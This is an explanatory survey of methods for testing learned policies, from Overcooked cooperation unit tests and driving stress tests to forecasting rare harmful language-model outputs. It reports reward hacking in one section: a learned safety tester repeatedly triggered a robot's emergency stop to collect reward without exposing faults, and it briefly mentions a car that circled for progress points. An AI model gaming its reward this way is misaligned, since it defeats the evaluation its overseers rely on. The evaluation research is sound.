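A unit test for a program consists of an input and the output the programmer expects. Suppose a program calculates the number of days in February and treats every fourth year as a leap year. It is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so random checks on recent dates would never expose the error. A programmer who knows the calendar adds a test for 1900, which should give 28 days, and this test exposes the error no matter how rarely anyone enters that year.

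A policy takes a situation as input and outputs a series of actions. A unit test therefore needs a concrete starting state, a behaviour that any competent agent should show there, and a time limit. Without the time limit, an agent that wanders at random might eventually pass.

Chae and colleagues' braking simulation never included a pedestrian who steps out, hesitates and turns back. A test for a driving policy could place such a pedestrian 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 36 km/h. The policy passes if the car avoids a collision and is moving again within five seconds of the pedestrian reaching the pavement.

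One version of this test isn't enough, because a learned policy may react to details that shouldn't matter. It might pass when the pedestrian hesitates for one second but fail when the hesitation lasts two. Ten distances, five walking speeds and three lengths of hesitation would give 150 versions. Knott and colleagues likewise wrote several versions of each situation, with the people and objects in slightly different places.

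### People as part of the environment

They tested their method on a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Only deliveries earn points, and each one earns both cooks 20. The agent controls one cook and a person controls the other.

From the agent's point of view, the person is part of the environment, like the pedestrian in the braking simulation. If b is the partner's action, h the history of the game and π_H the partner's policy, the agent faces the transition probabilities

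P′(s′ | s, h, a) = Σ_b π_H(b | s, h) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

The agent sees the whole kitchen but doesn't know π_H, so its situation is only partially observable. In the same kitchen state, its partner could be an expert, a beginner or someone who has left the keyboard, and the agent can tell which only from the partner's earlier moves. Knott and colleagues therefore gave their agents recurrent networks to remember those moves.

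People also change their behaviour once they have to deal with an agent, so recordings from before deployment can't show exactly what the agent will face afterwards. A small group of volunteers invited to play with it will rarely produce the unusual behaviour that matters, and in early trials people differed so much that the researchers would have needed huge samples to learn anything.

### Three classes of kitchen test

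Since edge cases can arise from the state of the kitchen or from the partner, the researchers divided their tests into three classes:

- Unusual states: a finished soup is standing on a counter, and the agent should pick it up and deliver it. The right response is the same whoever the partner is. Other tests in this class cover the counters with objects or start the agent off holding something useless.
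- Unusual partners: the partner is carrying a soup and stubbornly walks towards the delivery point, but the agent is in the way and should move.
- Partners recognisable only from memory: the partner stands still. At any one moment, a player who has gone away looks just like one who is about to move, so the agent has to remember the previous steps and then take over the partner's work.

To find such situations, Knott and colleagues first brainstormed what could go wrong. They turned each idea into one or two concrete scenes where the correct behaviour would be obvious to a person, and dropped the few ideas for which they couldn't do this. Then they trained several agents, watched them play, and played with them in odd ways to find more weaknesses. They developed this procedure in existing kitchens, then wrote new tests for four new kitchens to avoid fitting the method to the ones they already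 knew.

A low score could mean the tests are unfair, so the researchers also ran them on a hand-built planner. This program lists the jobs that need doing, chooses one and works out a route. At its most capable settings, it passed 86% of the tests with unusual states, 95% of those with unusual partners and 75% of those that should require memory.

The last figure is surprising because the planner has almost no memory. Knott and colleagues take the three results as a sign that the tests capture reasonable behaviour. But the 75% also suggests that many of the memory tests don't require memory. A cook who always does the most urgent job will take over from an absent partner without noticing the absence, so passing these tests is weak evidence that an agent can recognise what kind of partner it has.

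### What the average reward missed

The researchers trained their agents with two kinds of simulated partners. Some were neural networks that had learned to copy recorded human games, and others were versions of the planner with human weaknesses such as pauses and limited foresight. The researchers ran each trained agent 50 times on the unit tests and measured how often it succeeded. For comparison, they measured its average reward with 20 simulated partners that it hadn't trained with.

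None of the trained agents scored above 65%, which is low enough to show a problem without any statistical calculation. By the rule of three, even 50 successes in 50 independent runs would not have ruled out a failure rate of about 6% in the tested situations.

The average reward can be a poor measure of how well even the simulated partners handle unusual states. The imitators passed only 21% of the tests with unusual states, while the planners with settings fitted to human play passed 81%. Their average rewards were 71.8 and 77.7 points, a difference of less than a third of the points for one soup.

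One change to the training raised most test scores without raising the average reward. Normally, every training game starts in the same way. When the researchers instead started games from varied moments in recordings of two people playing, test scores rose in all but one combination of test class and partner type. The average reward stayed level for agents trained with imitators and fell for those trained with planners. A developer who looked only at the reward would have rejected this change, even though it made the agents better at handling unfamiliar situations.

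Other changes had similar effects on both measures. Training with a group of imitators instead of one raised test scores and reward, but a group of planners had no effect or lowered both. The researchers suspect that the planners differed so much from each other that learning became too hard. A mixed group of imitators and planners, however, improved the reward but not the test scores, probably because the 20 partners used to measure the reward were the same mixture. That improvement came entirely from one of the four kitchens.

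These results show that the tests measure something the average reward doesn't. It is less certain that they measure the right thing, because the study didn't check whether agents with higher test scores also cooperate better with real people.

### Why a hostile partner teaches the agent nothing

In Go, researchers found KataGo's weaknesses by training an opponent to beat it. The same approach fails in a cooperative game, because a partner trained to lower the agent's score can stand in front of the delivery point. No agent could earn points with such a partner, so the failure doesn't measure the agent's skill.

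Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, propose a restriction that rules out this kind of sabotage. The adversary looks for the policy π_adv that

minimises U(π_agent, π_adv), provided that π_adv is a best response to some policy π′

where U is the expected return of the pair. In other words, the adversary may choose only behaviour that would be ideal with at least one possible partner.

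Suppose two cooks, the agent and an adversary, have to walk round a table. They earn 1 point if both go the same way round, 0 if they go in different directions, and −1 if the adversary blocks the way. An unrestricted adversary always blocks. The restriction rules this out because blocking is never the best response to any partner. If the agent always goes clockwise, the restricted adversary goes anticlockwise, which is the best response to an anticlockwise partner. The agent then scores 0 and can learn not to rely on everyone going clockwise.

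The researchers found this weakness in Overcooked. An agent that scored 240 points with a copy of itself scored only 4.6 with the restricted adversary. The agent's policy depended on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, but the adversary went anticlockwise, and each waited for the other to move. A policy that is ideal with some imaginable partner may still be one that nobody would follow, so the result doesn't show how often a human partner would cause this failure, although people obviously do walk anticlockwise.

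### What hand-written tests leave out

Knott and colleagues dropped ambiguous situations, which made their tests easy to mark but left out part of what makes cooperation difficult. For example, if a pot needs an onion, the soup will soon need a dish, and the partner's hands are empty, the agent could reasonably fetch either the onion or the dish. They suggest that future tests could accept any of several reasonable responses, though someone would still have to decide which responses to accept.

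Handwritten tests cover only the situations their writers think of or notice, so a perfect score would show only that an agent handles those situations. With an average over random episodes, a tester can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate under the same conditions. Hand-picked situations don't allow this, because nobody knows how often they occur or what share of all dangerous situations they represent.

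Scenario catalogues for driving have the same limit. The Euro NCAP pedestrian test uses a fixed set of situations with prescribed speeds and movements, so people can compare cars under the same conditions. The braking system of Chae and colleagues passed the test, but the test couldn't reveal that the system had collisions when the time to collision was shorter. A longer catalogue couldn't cover everything either. If a street scene had just ten features with four possible values each, there would be more than a million combinations.

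A test environment can also be too simple to reveal some weaknesses. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately for each kitchen, each playing only with a copy of itself, and then paired them with one another. They repeated this with training games that started from states taken from games between different agents. The table shows average scores. The last row is from a new kitchen in which only one cook can see the recipe.

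| Kitchen | Ordinary starts: own copy | Ordinary starts: other agents | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Hidden recipe | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |

In the older kitchens, varied starts helped a lot, even though the agents still practised only with themselves. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked come mostly from unfamiliar states. This fits what Knott and colleagues found about varied starts, but "mostly" is too strong for Coordination Ring, where 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained.

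Varying the starting states helped much less in the kitchen with the hidden recipe. Agents trained with copies of themselves invent private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, that other agents don't understand. In the original game, both cooks can see everything, so it can't be used to test whether an agent can give an unfamiliar partner information the partner lacks.

### Tests that work for more than one policy

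Developers usually train many versions of a policy, and writing new tests for each would be a lot of work. The kitchen tests don't depend on a particular policy, but tests that a program generates to make one policy fail may be useless for the next. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to pick reusable tests from a large pool.

In their method, a test case x is a starting state together with a number that fixes all later chance events, so a policy that always picks its most likely action behaves the same way every time. They run m different policies on each case and calculate

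difficulty(x) = (number of policies that fail) / m, or 0 if every policy fails

With 15 policies, a case that 14 fail scores 0.93, but a case that all 15 fail scores zero because it may be impossible. For example, a game might start with an enemy too close for the player to escape.

Sorting the cases into a grid avoids collecting thousands of nearly identical ones. One axis measures how much the policies' observations vary, and the other measures how confident the policies are in their first action. Only the most difficult case in each cell stays in the test suite.

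They tried this on simplified versions of four Atari games, counting a failure if the game ended within ten steps. They then tested twenty policies that had played no part in selecting the cases. In one experiment, these policies failed more often on cases selected with 15 policies than on cases selected because a single policy had failed them. The difference was about 23 percentage points in Asterix, 15 in Breakout, 14 in Seaquest and 6 in Space Invaders. The solvability check mattered most in Space Invaders, where about half of the cases selected with a single policy were ones that none of the policies could pass. Selecting cases with more policies made the tests harder, but each added policy made less difference, while the computation needed rose in proportion to the number of policies.

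The selection favours common weaknesses, which is useful early in development but less useful for finding rare failures. A case that only one policy in 15 fails scores 0.07, and any harder case replaces it in its cell, even if that policy is the one the developer wants to deploy. The solvability rule also discards cases that would reveal a weakness shared by every policy in the group. If every Go program in a group misjudges large rings, for example, the method could mark a ring position as impossible, although amateurs know how to handle it.

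### Later tests of cooperation

Instead of writing a partner's every move, a designer can describe what kind of partner to test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, do this by adding points to or subtracting them from a partner's reward for particular events in the game. They train partners with many such preferences, then select a varied group that calls for different responses from the agent. An agent's score with each partner is

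return of the agent with this partner / return of an agent trained specifically for this partner

This keeps a clumsy partner from making a good agent look bad. The researchers ranked five training methods this way in two Overcooked kitchens and compared the results with rankings from games with people. The rankings were identical in one kitchen, and in the other only two adjacent methods traded places. Rankings from games with simulated partners that imitated people matched the human ranking equally well in one kitchen but less well in the other. Five methods and two kitchens are a small sample. The designer also still has to choose the events, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to make the list complete.

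Fixed groups of partners are still common. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) pairs its agent with 12 unseen partners, in both roles, for 120 episodes per evaluation. Other papers use real people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), participants played Overcooked in a web browser without knowing which method had produced their partner, then rated how well they had coordinated from 1 to 7.

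*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) contains the language-model tests most similar to the kitchen tests. Each of its 240 tasks puts a model in a small team with a scripted teammate who causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a crucial fact. Language models classify what the tested model says, and the classification determines the teammate's next prewritten line. A program checks the final result.

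Ninety-four of these tasks come from records of real events, including aviation accidents and clinical cases, so the designers didn't have to imagine every problem. They also keep 80 tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test.

Each model first does the task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it solves count towards its score. Like the planner in the kitchen, this separates an inability to do the task from a failure to handle the teammate. With well-behaved teammates, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.8%. When a teammate caused a problem, it scored 76.6%, the highest of the 18 models at their default settings. Seemingly irrelevant details affected the results here too. In a separate comparison of tasks where a model should help without being asked, three models helped in 92% of runs on a quiet working day but only 72% on a busy one.

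Some of the low scores depend on a debatable idea of correct behaviour. In one negotiation over camping supplies, the best split is worth 39 points to the two sides combined. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed it but accepted a 37-point split when the other side threatened to leave, which counts as giving in and scores zero. A sensible person might do the same rather than risk having no deal. Under pressure, the leading models reached the best deal in only 14% of such tests, but the deals they reached were worth 95% of the maximum on average. Wu and colleagues found that only one pair had reached the best joint deal in the 13 real negotiations behind some of these tasks, in which people bargained for their own points.

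## Searching for failures automatically and estimating their frequency

A hand-written test only covers situations someone has thought of. A program can instead run a policy through thousands of simulated situations to look for failures. A failure found this way shows that the policy can fail, but not how often it will. If the program finds a crash within five episodes that it chose because they looked dangerous, the policy won't necessarily crash on every fifth trip.

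We may also learn little about the policy from finding a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that collision, and a simulator can almost always produce one like it, so we need to know how likely such a swerve is.

Random episodes give the right failure rate on average, but a precise estimate takes a very large number of them. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million episodes, according to a rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026).

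### Testing hard cases more often

With importance sampling, a tester can concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. Let p(x) be the probability that an ordinary episode starts from condition x, and f(x) the probability that the policy then fails. The failure rate is

F = p(x₁)f(x₁) + p(x₂)f(x₂) + …

Suppose the tester draws the starting conditions from another distribution, q, which favours the hard ones. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

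F = q(x₁) × [p(x₁)/q(x₁)] × f(x₁) + q(x₂) × [p(x₂)/q(x₂)] × f(x₂) + …

This is the average of f(x) × p(x)/q(x) over conditions drawn from q. The tester runs n episodes, counts each failure as p(x)/q(x) and each success as zero, and divides the total by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to F over many repetitions of the procedure. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) points out that q has to cover every condition in which the system can fail.

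For example, a car might meet two kinds of crossing. In 99.9% of episodes the view is clear, and the policy fails once in 100 million. In the other 0.1% a parked van hides a child, and the policy fails once in 100. The overall failure rate is about one in 100,000, and nearly all the failures happen in episodes with a van. If the tester sampled 10,000 episodes at random, only about ten would include a van, so the tester would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

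If the tester instead gives each kind of crossing half of the 10,000 episodes, the 5,000 episodes with a van produce about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.00001, the true rate. The standard error is about 20% of that rate. Ordinary testing would need 2.5 million episodes for the same precision.

The sepsis researchers used weights of this kind to score treatment policies, but they had to work with the treatments doctors had already given. A tester with a simulator can choose q, and can also correct p later without running new episodes. If vans turn out to hide children in 0.2% of real episodes, the weights of those failures double, and so does the estimate.

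The best choice of q makes the variance of the estimate as small as possible. That variance is

(p(x₁)²f(x₁)/q(x₁) + p(x₂)²f(x₂)/q(x₂) + … − F²) / n

Making q(x) slightly larger reduces the term for x at a rate of p(x)²f(x)/q(x)². At the best q, this rate is the same for every condition, because otherwise the tester could gain by moving some episodes from one condition to another. Therefore

q(x) ∝ p(x) × √f(x)

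If one condition causes failures 100 times as often as another that is equally common, the tester should test it ten times as often. In the crossing example, p(x)√f(x) is about 0.0001 for both kinds, so the even split was best.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker versions

In practice, the tester doesn't know f(x). *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), which proves the square-root rule, replaces f(x) with a neural network's prediction of how likely the policy is to fail from each starting condition. The paper tests this on two simulated tasks. In one, the policy drives a racing car around randomly generated tracks and fails if the car hits a wall. In the other, the policy has to keep a humanoid body standing from a random initial pose and fails if the body falls.

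Training such a predictor directly would require many failures of the finished policy. The typical humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting 100 falls would take 11 million episodes, while training the policy itself took fewer than 300,000.

Earlier versions of the policy fell more often, and the training process had already recorded their starting poses and results. Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on these records. Its inputs are the starting pose, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training process was adding to the policy's actions. To predict failures of the finished policy, they set the last two inputs to match that policy.

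To find a failure, the search draws 10,000 random poses, runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeats this until the body falls. For driving, it chooses the track with the highest predicted failure probability out of 1,000. This saves time because evaluating the predictor takes much less computation than simulating an episode.

To estimate the failure rate, they draw random conditions and keep each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. To the extent that the predictions are accurate, the conditions they keep follow the best q. The table compares both uses of the predictor with random testing. The search results are medians over five trained policies for each task, and the estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

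| Episodes needed | Driving, random | Driving, with predictor | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find a first failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

A developer who tested the humanoid policy for 300,000 random episodes, more than were used to train it, would still have about a 7% chance of seeing no fall. Training the predictor took 70 minutes, and finding a fall with it then took about six minutes, compared with 77 hours with random testing.

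The predictor speeds up the search for failures much more than it speeds up the estimate of their frequency. For the humanoid, the search needs about 3,300 times fewer episodes, and the estimate 34 times fewer. A search can succeed by finding the same weakness every time, but an estimate has to include all the common ways of failing in the right proportions.

Uesato and colleagues also used their estimates to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid policy, saved at different points in training. In their random tests, 36 of the versions never failed, so these tests could not distinguish between them. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The last version was not the most reliable, because failures were so rare during training that it no longer reduced them steadily.

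### When strong policies fail in new ways

This method assumes that weak and strong versions of a policy fail in related ways. The predictions don't have to be accurate in absolute terms. If every predicted probability is ten times too high, the same poses still rank highest, and q stays the same because it depends only on the proportions. The method fails if the predictor ranks the conditions wrongly.

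Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final policy's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions. For example, if early versions of a driving policy crash in sharp bends because they steer too late, the predictor would direct most of the tests to bends, even if the final version crashes mostly at the end of long straights because it is the first to have learned to reach top speed.

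An unbiased estimate can still be misleading if it is based on wrong predictions. Suppose that in the crossing example, low sun blinds the camera in another 0.1% of episodes, and the policy fails in one in 100 of these too. The true failure rate is now two in 100,000. If the predictor treats these episodes like any other clear crossing, only about five of the 10,000 test episodes include low sun, and there is a 95% chance that none of the five fails. The estimate is then about one in 100,000, half the true rate, and the developer can't detect the mistake from the data. In most of the remaining cases, a single failure with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to roughly ten times the true rate. These rare overestimates make the estimate correct on average over many repeated tests, but a developer normally runs the test only once.

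Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes, and found that their assumption held well enough in these two tasks. For other tasks, they suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and relying on the random tests if they reveal several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes. But the random tests are unlikely to find any failures when they are very rare, which is when the developer depends most on the predictor.

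### Looking for the most likely path to a collision

Many failures depend on what happens after an episode starts, such as a gust of wind or a series of sensor errors. Adaptive stress testing, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to choose these disturbances. The tester becomes the agent, and the system under test becomes part of its environment. A recent version in Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the tester this return for an episode:

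log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … − (0 if there is a collision, otherwise α + c × d)

Here aₜ is the disturbance at step t, d is the closest distance between the vehicles, and α and c are positive numbers that set the penalty for not causing a collision. If the disturbances are independent, the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. The tester therefore searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a collision.

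Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft get too close. In 18 of 100 simulated encounters, the search found a sequence of pilot manoeuvres that brought the aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one encounter, ACAS X told the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb. The pilot responded five seconds later, but by then the two aircraft had crossed in altitude, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below.

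The search looked for the worst outcome in each encounter, so the 18% isn't a failure rate. A different version of ACAS X had near collisions in only about 0.017% of almost six million ordinary encounters generated from the same air traffic model. The other 82 encounters aren't necessarily safe either, because the search may have missed a near collision. Lee and colleagues also describe a variant of the search that looks for encounters in which a new system fails but an older one doesn't, which is useful for checking whether an update has introduced new problems.

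Warner and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the tester adds errors to the truck's measurement of the car's position. With random errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 episodes. With errors chosen by adaptive stress testing, it collided in 94.6% of 300 episodes. However, the method tended to repeat the same pattern, and its errors were much less likely under the assumed error model than those from the study's other method.

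Torc Robotics, the truck's developer, partly funded the study and employs three of the researchers. The error model is meant as an upper limit on the errors a sensor may make, and is not based on measurements of a real sensor. The collisions therefore reveal weaknesses in the planner, but their number does not indicate how often the truck would crash on a road.

### Fuzzing, near misses and splitting

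Fuzzing, a common way to test ordinary software, feeds the software many slightly altered inputs and keeps those that trigger new behaviour, so that it can alter them further. Search-based testing instead keeps the inputs that come closest to causing a failure. For a policy, the input can be a starting state or a sequence of disturbances, and the measure of closeness might be the smallest gap between two vehicles.

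Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, a recent method that uses near misses to guide its search. It uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of sensor errors. The tester runs the truck with each sequence, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, and retrains the model on them. After several rounds, 300 new sequences caused nine collisions. Adaptive stress testing caused far more, but the collisions from diffusion-based sampling were more varied and needed only sensor errors about as likely as those in the random tests.

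Warner and colleagues also calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid each collision. In four of the nine, it could not have braked hard enough. They attribute the other five to the planner. A developer fixing the planner can learn more from these five than from hundreds of similar collisions caused by improbable errors.

Splitting methods use near misses to estimate a failure rate. They break a rare event into a chain of more common ones, a principle that *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes as a sequence of nested events. Suppose that a car passes within 5 metres of a pedestrian in one episode out of ten. In a tenth of those episodes it passes within 4 metres, in a tenth of these within 3, and so on until it hits the pedestrian at the fifth stage. The collision rate is then

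0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

At each stage, the tester copies the runs that came close enough to failure and continues each copy with different random events. Five stages of 1,000 runs would give an estimate with a standard error of about 21%, whereas ordinary testing would need about 2.2 million runs for the same precision. The real saving is smaller because runs copied from the same original are similar.

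Splitting needs a measure that changes gradually as a failure approaches. Distance to a pedestrian works if the car fails by braking slightly too late. It works less well if the camera sometimes doesn't detect the pedestrian, because the near misses may then come from ordinary late braking rather than missed detections. Uesato and colleagues left splitting out of their comparison because their simulations output only whether a failure occurred, so splitting would have no intermediate stages to use.

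### Dangerous traffic with the right weights

Other drivers cause many of the situations that a driving policy has to handle. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to create such situations. Most of the time, these drivers behave like the people in recordings of real traffic. At selected moments, one of them is more likely than a real driver to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Weighting each crash of the test car by p/q corrects for this.

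Critical moments are rare in the data used to train these drivers, a problem that two of the same researchers, Liu and Feng, later described as the curse of rarity. The training process therefore removes the uncritical moments and connects the critical ones directly. In a simpler experiment, where the only aim was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of time steps. The simulated drivers trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while those trained on all the data made no progress.

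In the basic test, a simulated car drives 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. It crashed in 0.32% of episodes with the trained drivers, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, both kinds of traffic gave the same crash rate within the precision of the test. Reaching a set precision took 190 million episodes (76 million kilometres) with ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 episodes (about 36,000 kilometres) with the trained drivers. At a simulated copy of a German roundabout, using the trained drivers reduced the number from 8.9 million episodes to 3,760.

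Causing more crashes doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the crash rate. One variant of the training caused more and more crashes as it went on, but the resulting tests underestimated the rate, probably because the variant had specialised in some kinds of crash and neglected others.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two closed tracks and let it react to virtual traffic, which avoids the danger of staging near misses with real vehicles. Their estimates still depend on how well the model of ordinary traffic matches real drivers. If drivers sometimes do something the model gives zero probability, such as reversing on a motorway, weighting can't correct for it.

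### A tester that exploited its own reward

A learned tester also needs a reward, which its designer can get wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) tested a mobile robot that carries parts around a factory. The tester chose a simulated worker's walking speed and direction, and tried to make the robot hit the worker. Collisions didn't count if the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

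In the first version, the tester received a small reward for every time step the worker spent near the moving robot, and a much larger one for a collision. The simulated worker learned to step in front of the robot, trigger its emergency stop, move away until it started again, and repeat this until time ran out. This earned many small rewards without exposing a fault, much like the car that drove in circles to collect progress points.

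Huck and colleagues changed the reward so that the tester received only the highest risk reached during the episode, given at the end. They no longer saw reward hacking, and the test runs took 19% to 61% less time. The tester found more collisions than random movements did in 24 of 27 comparisons with the new reward, and in 19 with the old one. The tests used only nine different set-ups, which combined three starting positions with three settings of the robot's laser scanner, and each ran with three random seeds. The 27 comparisons are probably repeats of these nine set-ups, which makes them weaker evidence than 27 independent comparisons would be.

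The learned tester was only slightly better at finding different kinds of collision. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into eight or nine types, depending on the set-up. The improved tester found more types than random movements in four set-ups, fewer in one and the same number in the other four. A gap between the areas the laser scanner covered made one of these collisions possible, and engineers could fix this design flaw. One flaw can cause many collisions, so developers need to look at the types of collision as well as the total.

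### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A language model generates text partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer in one test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance for each prompt and uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt in a larger set will be.

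In most of their experiments, they asked about dangerous chemical and biological substances and calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. They could read this from the model's own word probabilities without generating thousands of answers. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They found that, for large n, it roughly follows

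−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the sentence, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm of the chance then shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in n, so the formula predicts a chance of about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. A test with 1,000 prompts and one answer to each would almost certainly show no harm.

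When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the smallest of which was 100 prompts, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. These underestimates matter most to developers because they could make a model seem safe to release.

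The experiments used Claude models from 2024 and covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Both sets of prompts also came from the same source, so the forecasts don't account for attackers who change their prompts when the first ones fail. Such attackers can make rare failures common, as opponents did with the Go programs.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of a rare output for a fixed prompt. The method changes the model's parameters to make the output more common, generates answers with the altered model, and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

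This weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities differ by only 2% at every token, the weight after 500 tokens can reach almost 20,000, and a single answer could dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues therefore limit how far the altered model can drift from the original, and tighten the limit when the weights become too uneven.

They tested this on more than 300 rare events, some with a probability of only one in a billion. In the group of events they could verify best, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for probabilities below one in 10 million, including the computation for changing the model. The estimates were still rough. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 128 answers per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such events were on average within a factor of about 16 of the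 true probability. The larger of the two models tested has 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were artificial, with known probabilities. A harmful series of actions by an agent would be much longer and harder to define.

### What a proof can cover

None of these methods can show that a policy never fails, but formal verification can, at least for a mathematical model of the policy and its surroundings. Lee and colleagues describe two main approaches. Model checking examines every state and every possible path, while theorem proving derives the desired property from the equations that describe the system. The property may still be true if a prover finds no proof.

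Model checking works well when the number of states is small. In the AI Clinician's model, which has 750 patient states, a computer can calculate the exact probability of death under any policy by solving 750 equations. The result would have no sampling error but would still ignore differences between patients in the same state.

The braking system of Chae and colleagues describes each situation with 15 numbers. Dividing each number's range into 100 steps gives 10³⁰ states, which would take a computer about 30 trillion years to check at a billion per second. Model checkers can rule out many paths without examining them one by one, but Lee and colleagues say that scale is still the main difficulty and that applications often use a simplified model or check only part of the system. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also says that neither verification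 nor the search for individual failures scales well enough for real-world systems.

The size of the state space matters less if the rule is simple. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b stops after v²/(2b) metres. If it always starts braking while a stationary pedestrian is farther away than that, it stops in time. This proof covers every speed and distance without checking each one. A similar proof is much harder for a trained neural network, which has thousands or millions of parameters instead of one such formula.

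A developer can sometimes avoid this problem by adding a simple emergency rule that overrides the network and proving only that the rule works. But the proof above applies only if the brakes respond immediately, the road is dry, the distance measurement is correct and the pedestrian stands still.

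## Deciding whether a tested policy may be deployed

The proof about the braking car covers only dry roads because whoever wrote it assumed a dry road. Simulator tests are limited in a similar way, because people decide which situations the simulator can produce and which events count as failures. If they overlook the same things as the people who wrote the formalisation, a policy can pass every test and still be dangerous.

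### Tests with the same gaps as the policy

Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use, and h(x) the probability that the policy causes serious harm in it. The real rate of harm is

H = p(x₁)h(x₁) + p(x₂)h(x₂) + …

over every situation that can occur. A simulated test estimates a different sum:

T = p_sim(x₁)f(x₁) + p_sim(x₂)f(x₂) + …

This sum covers only the situations the simulator can produce. p_sim is how often it produces them, and f is the probability of an event the tester has defined as a failure. Importance sampling, splitting and learned testers estimate T with fewer episodes, but they don't bring T closer to H. Testers can't tell from the results whether the simulator leaves out a situation or the definition of failure leaves out a harm.

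The braking simulation of Chae and colleagues has no lorry behind the car, so a search for the most likely collision would find only collisions with the pedestrian, however long it ran.

One easy remedy is to have someone other than the reward's designer define failure. Traffic law is a good source of definitions because it forbids many things that seldom lead to a crash. But every added rule produces more alarms for people to review, and some will be false, such as when a police officer waves a car across a solid line.

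Data from real roads include situations that nobody thought to simulate. But collecting the data exposes people on those roads to the policy before anyone knows its weaknesses, and the RAND mileage calculation shows how slowly such data accumulate. Outside testers don't share the developer's habits of thought, but they need data that companies may prefer to keep private.

### People adapt to the policy

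Even a simulator that matched today's traffic exactly could become outdated once the policy was in use, because the policy can change the activity it was designed for. Gilbert and colleagues call this exo-feedback. They suggest, for example, that video recommendations might push YouTube creators towards outrage and conspiracy theories, and that smart thermostats may change what people consider a comfortable home.

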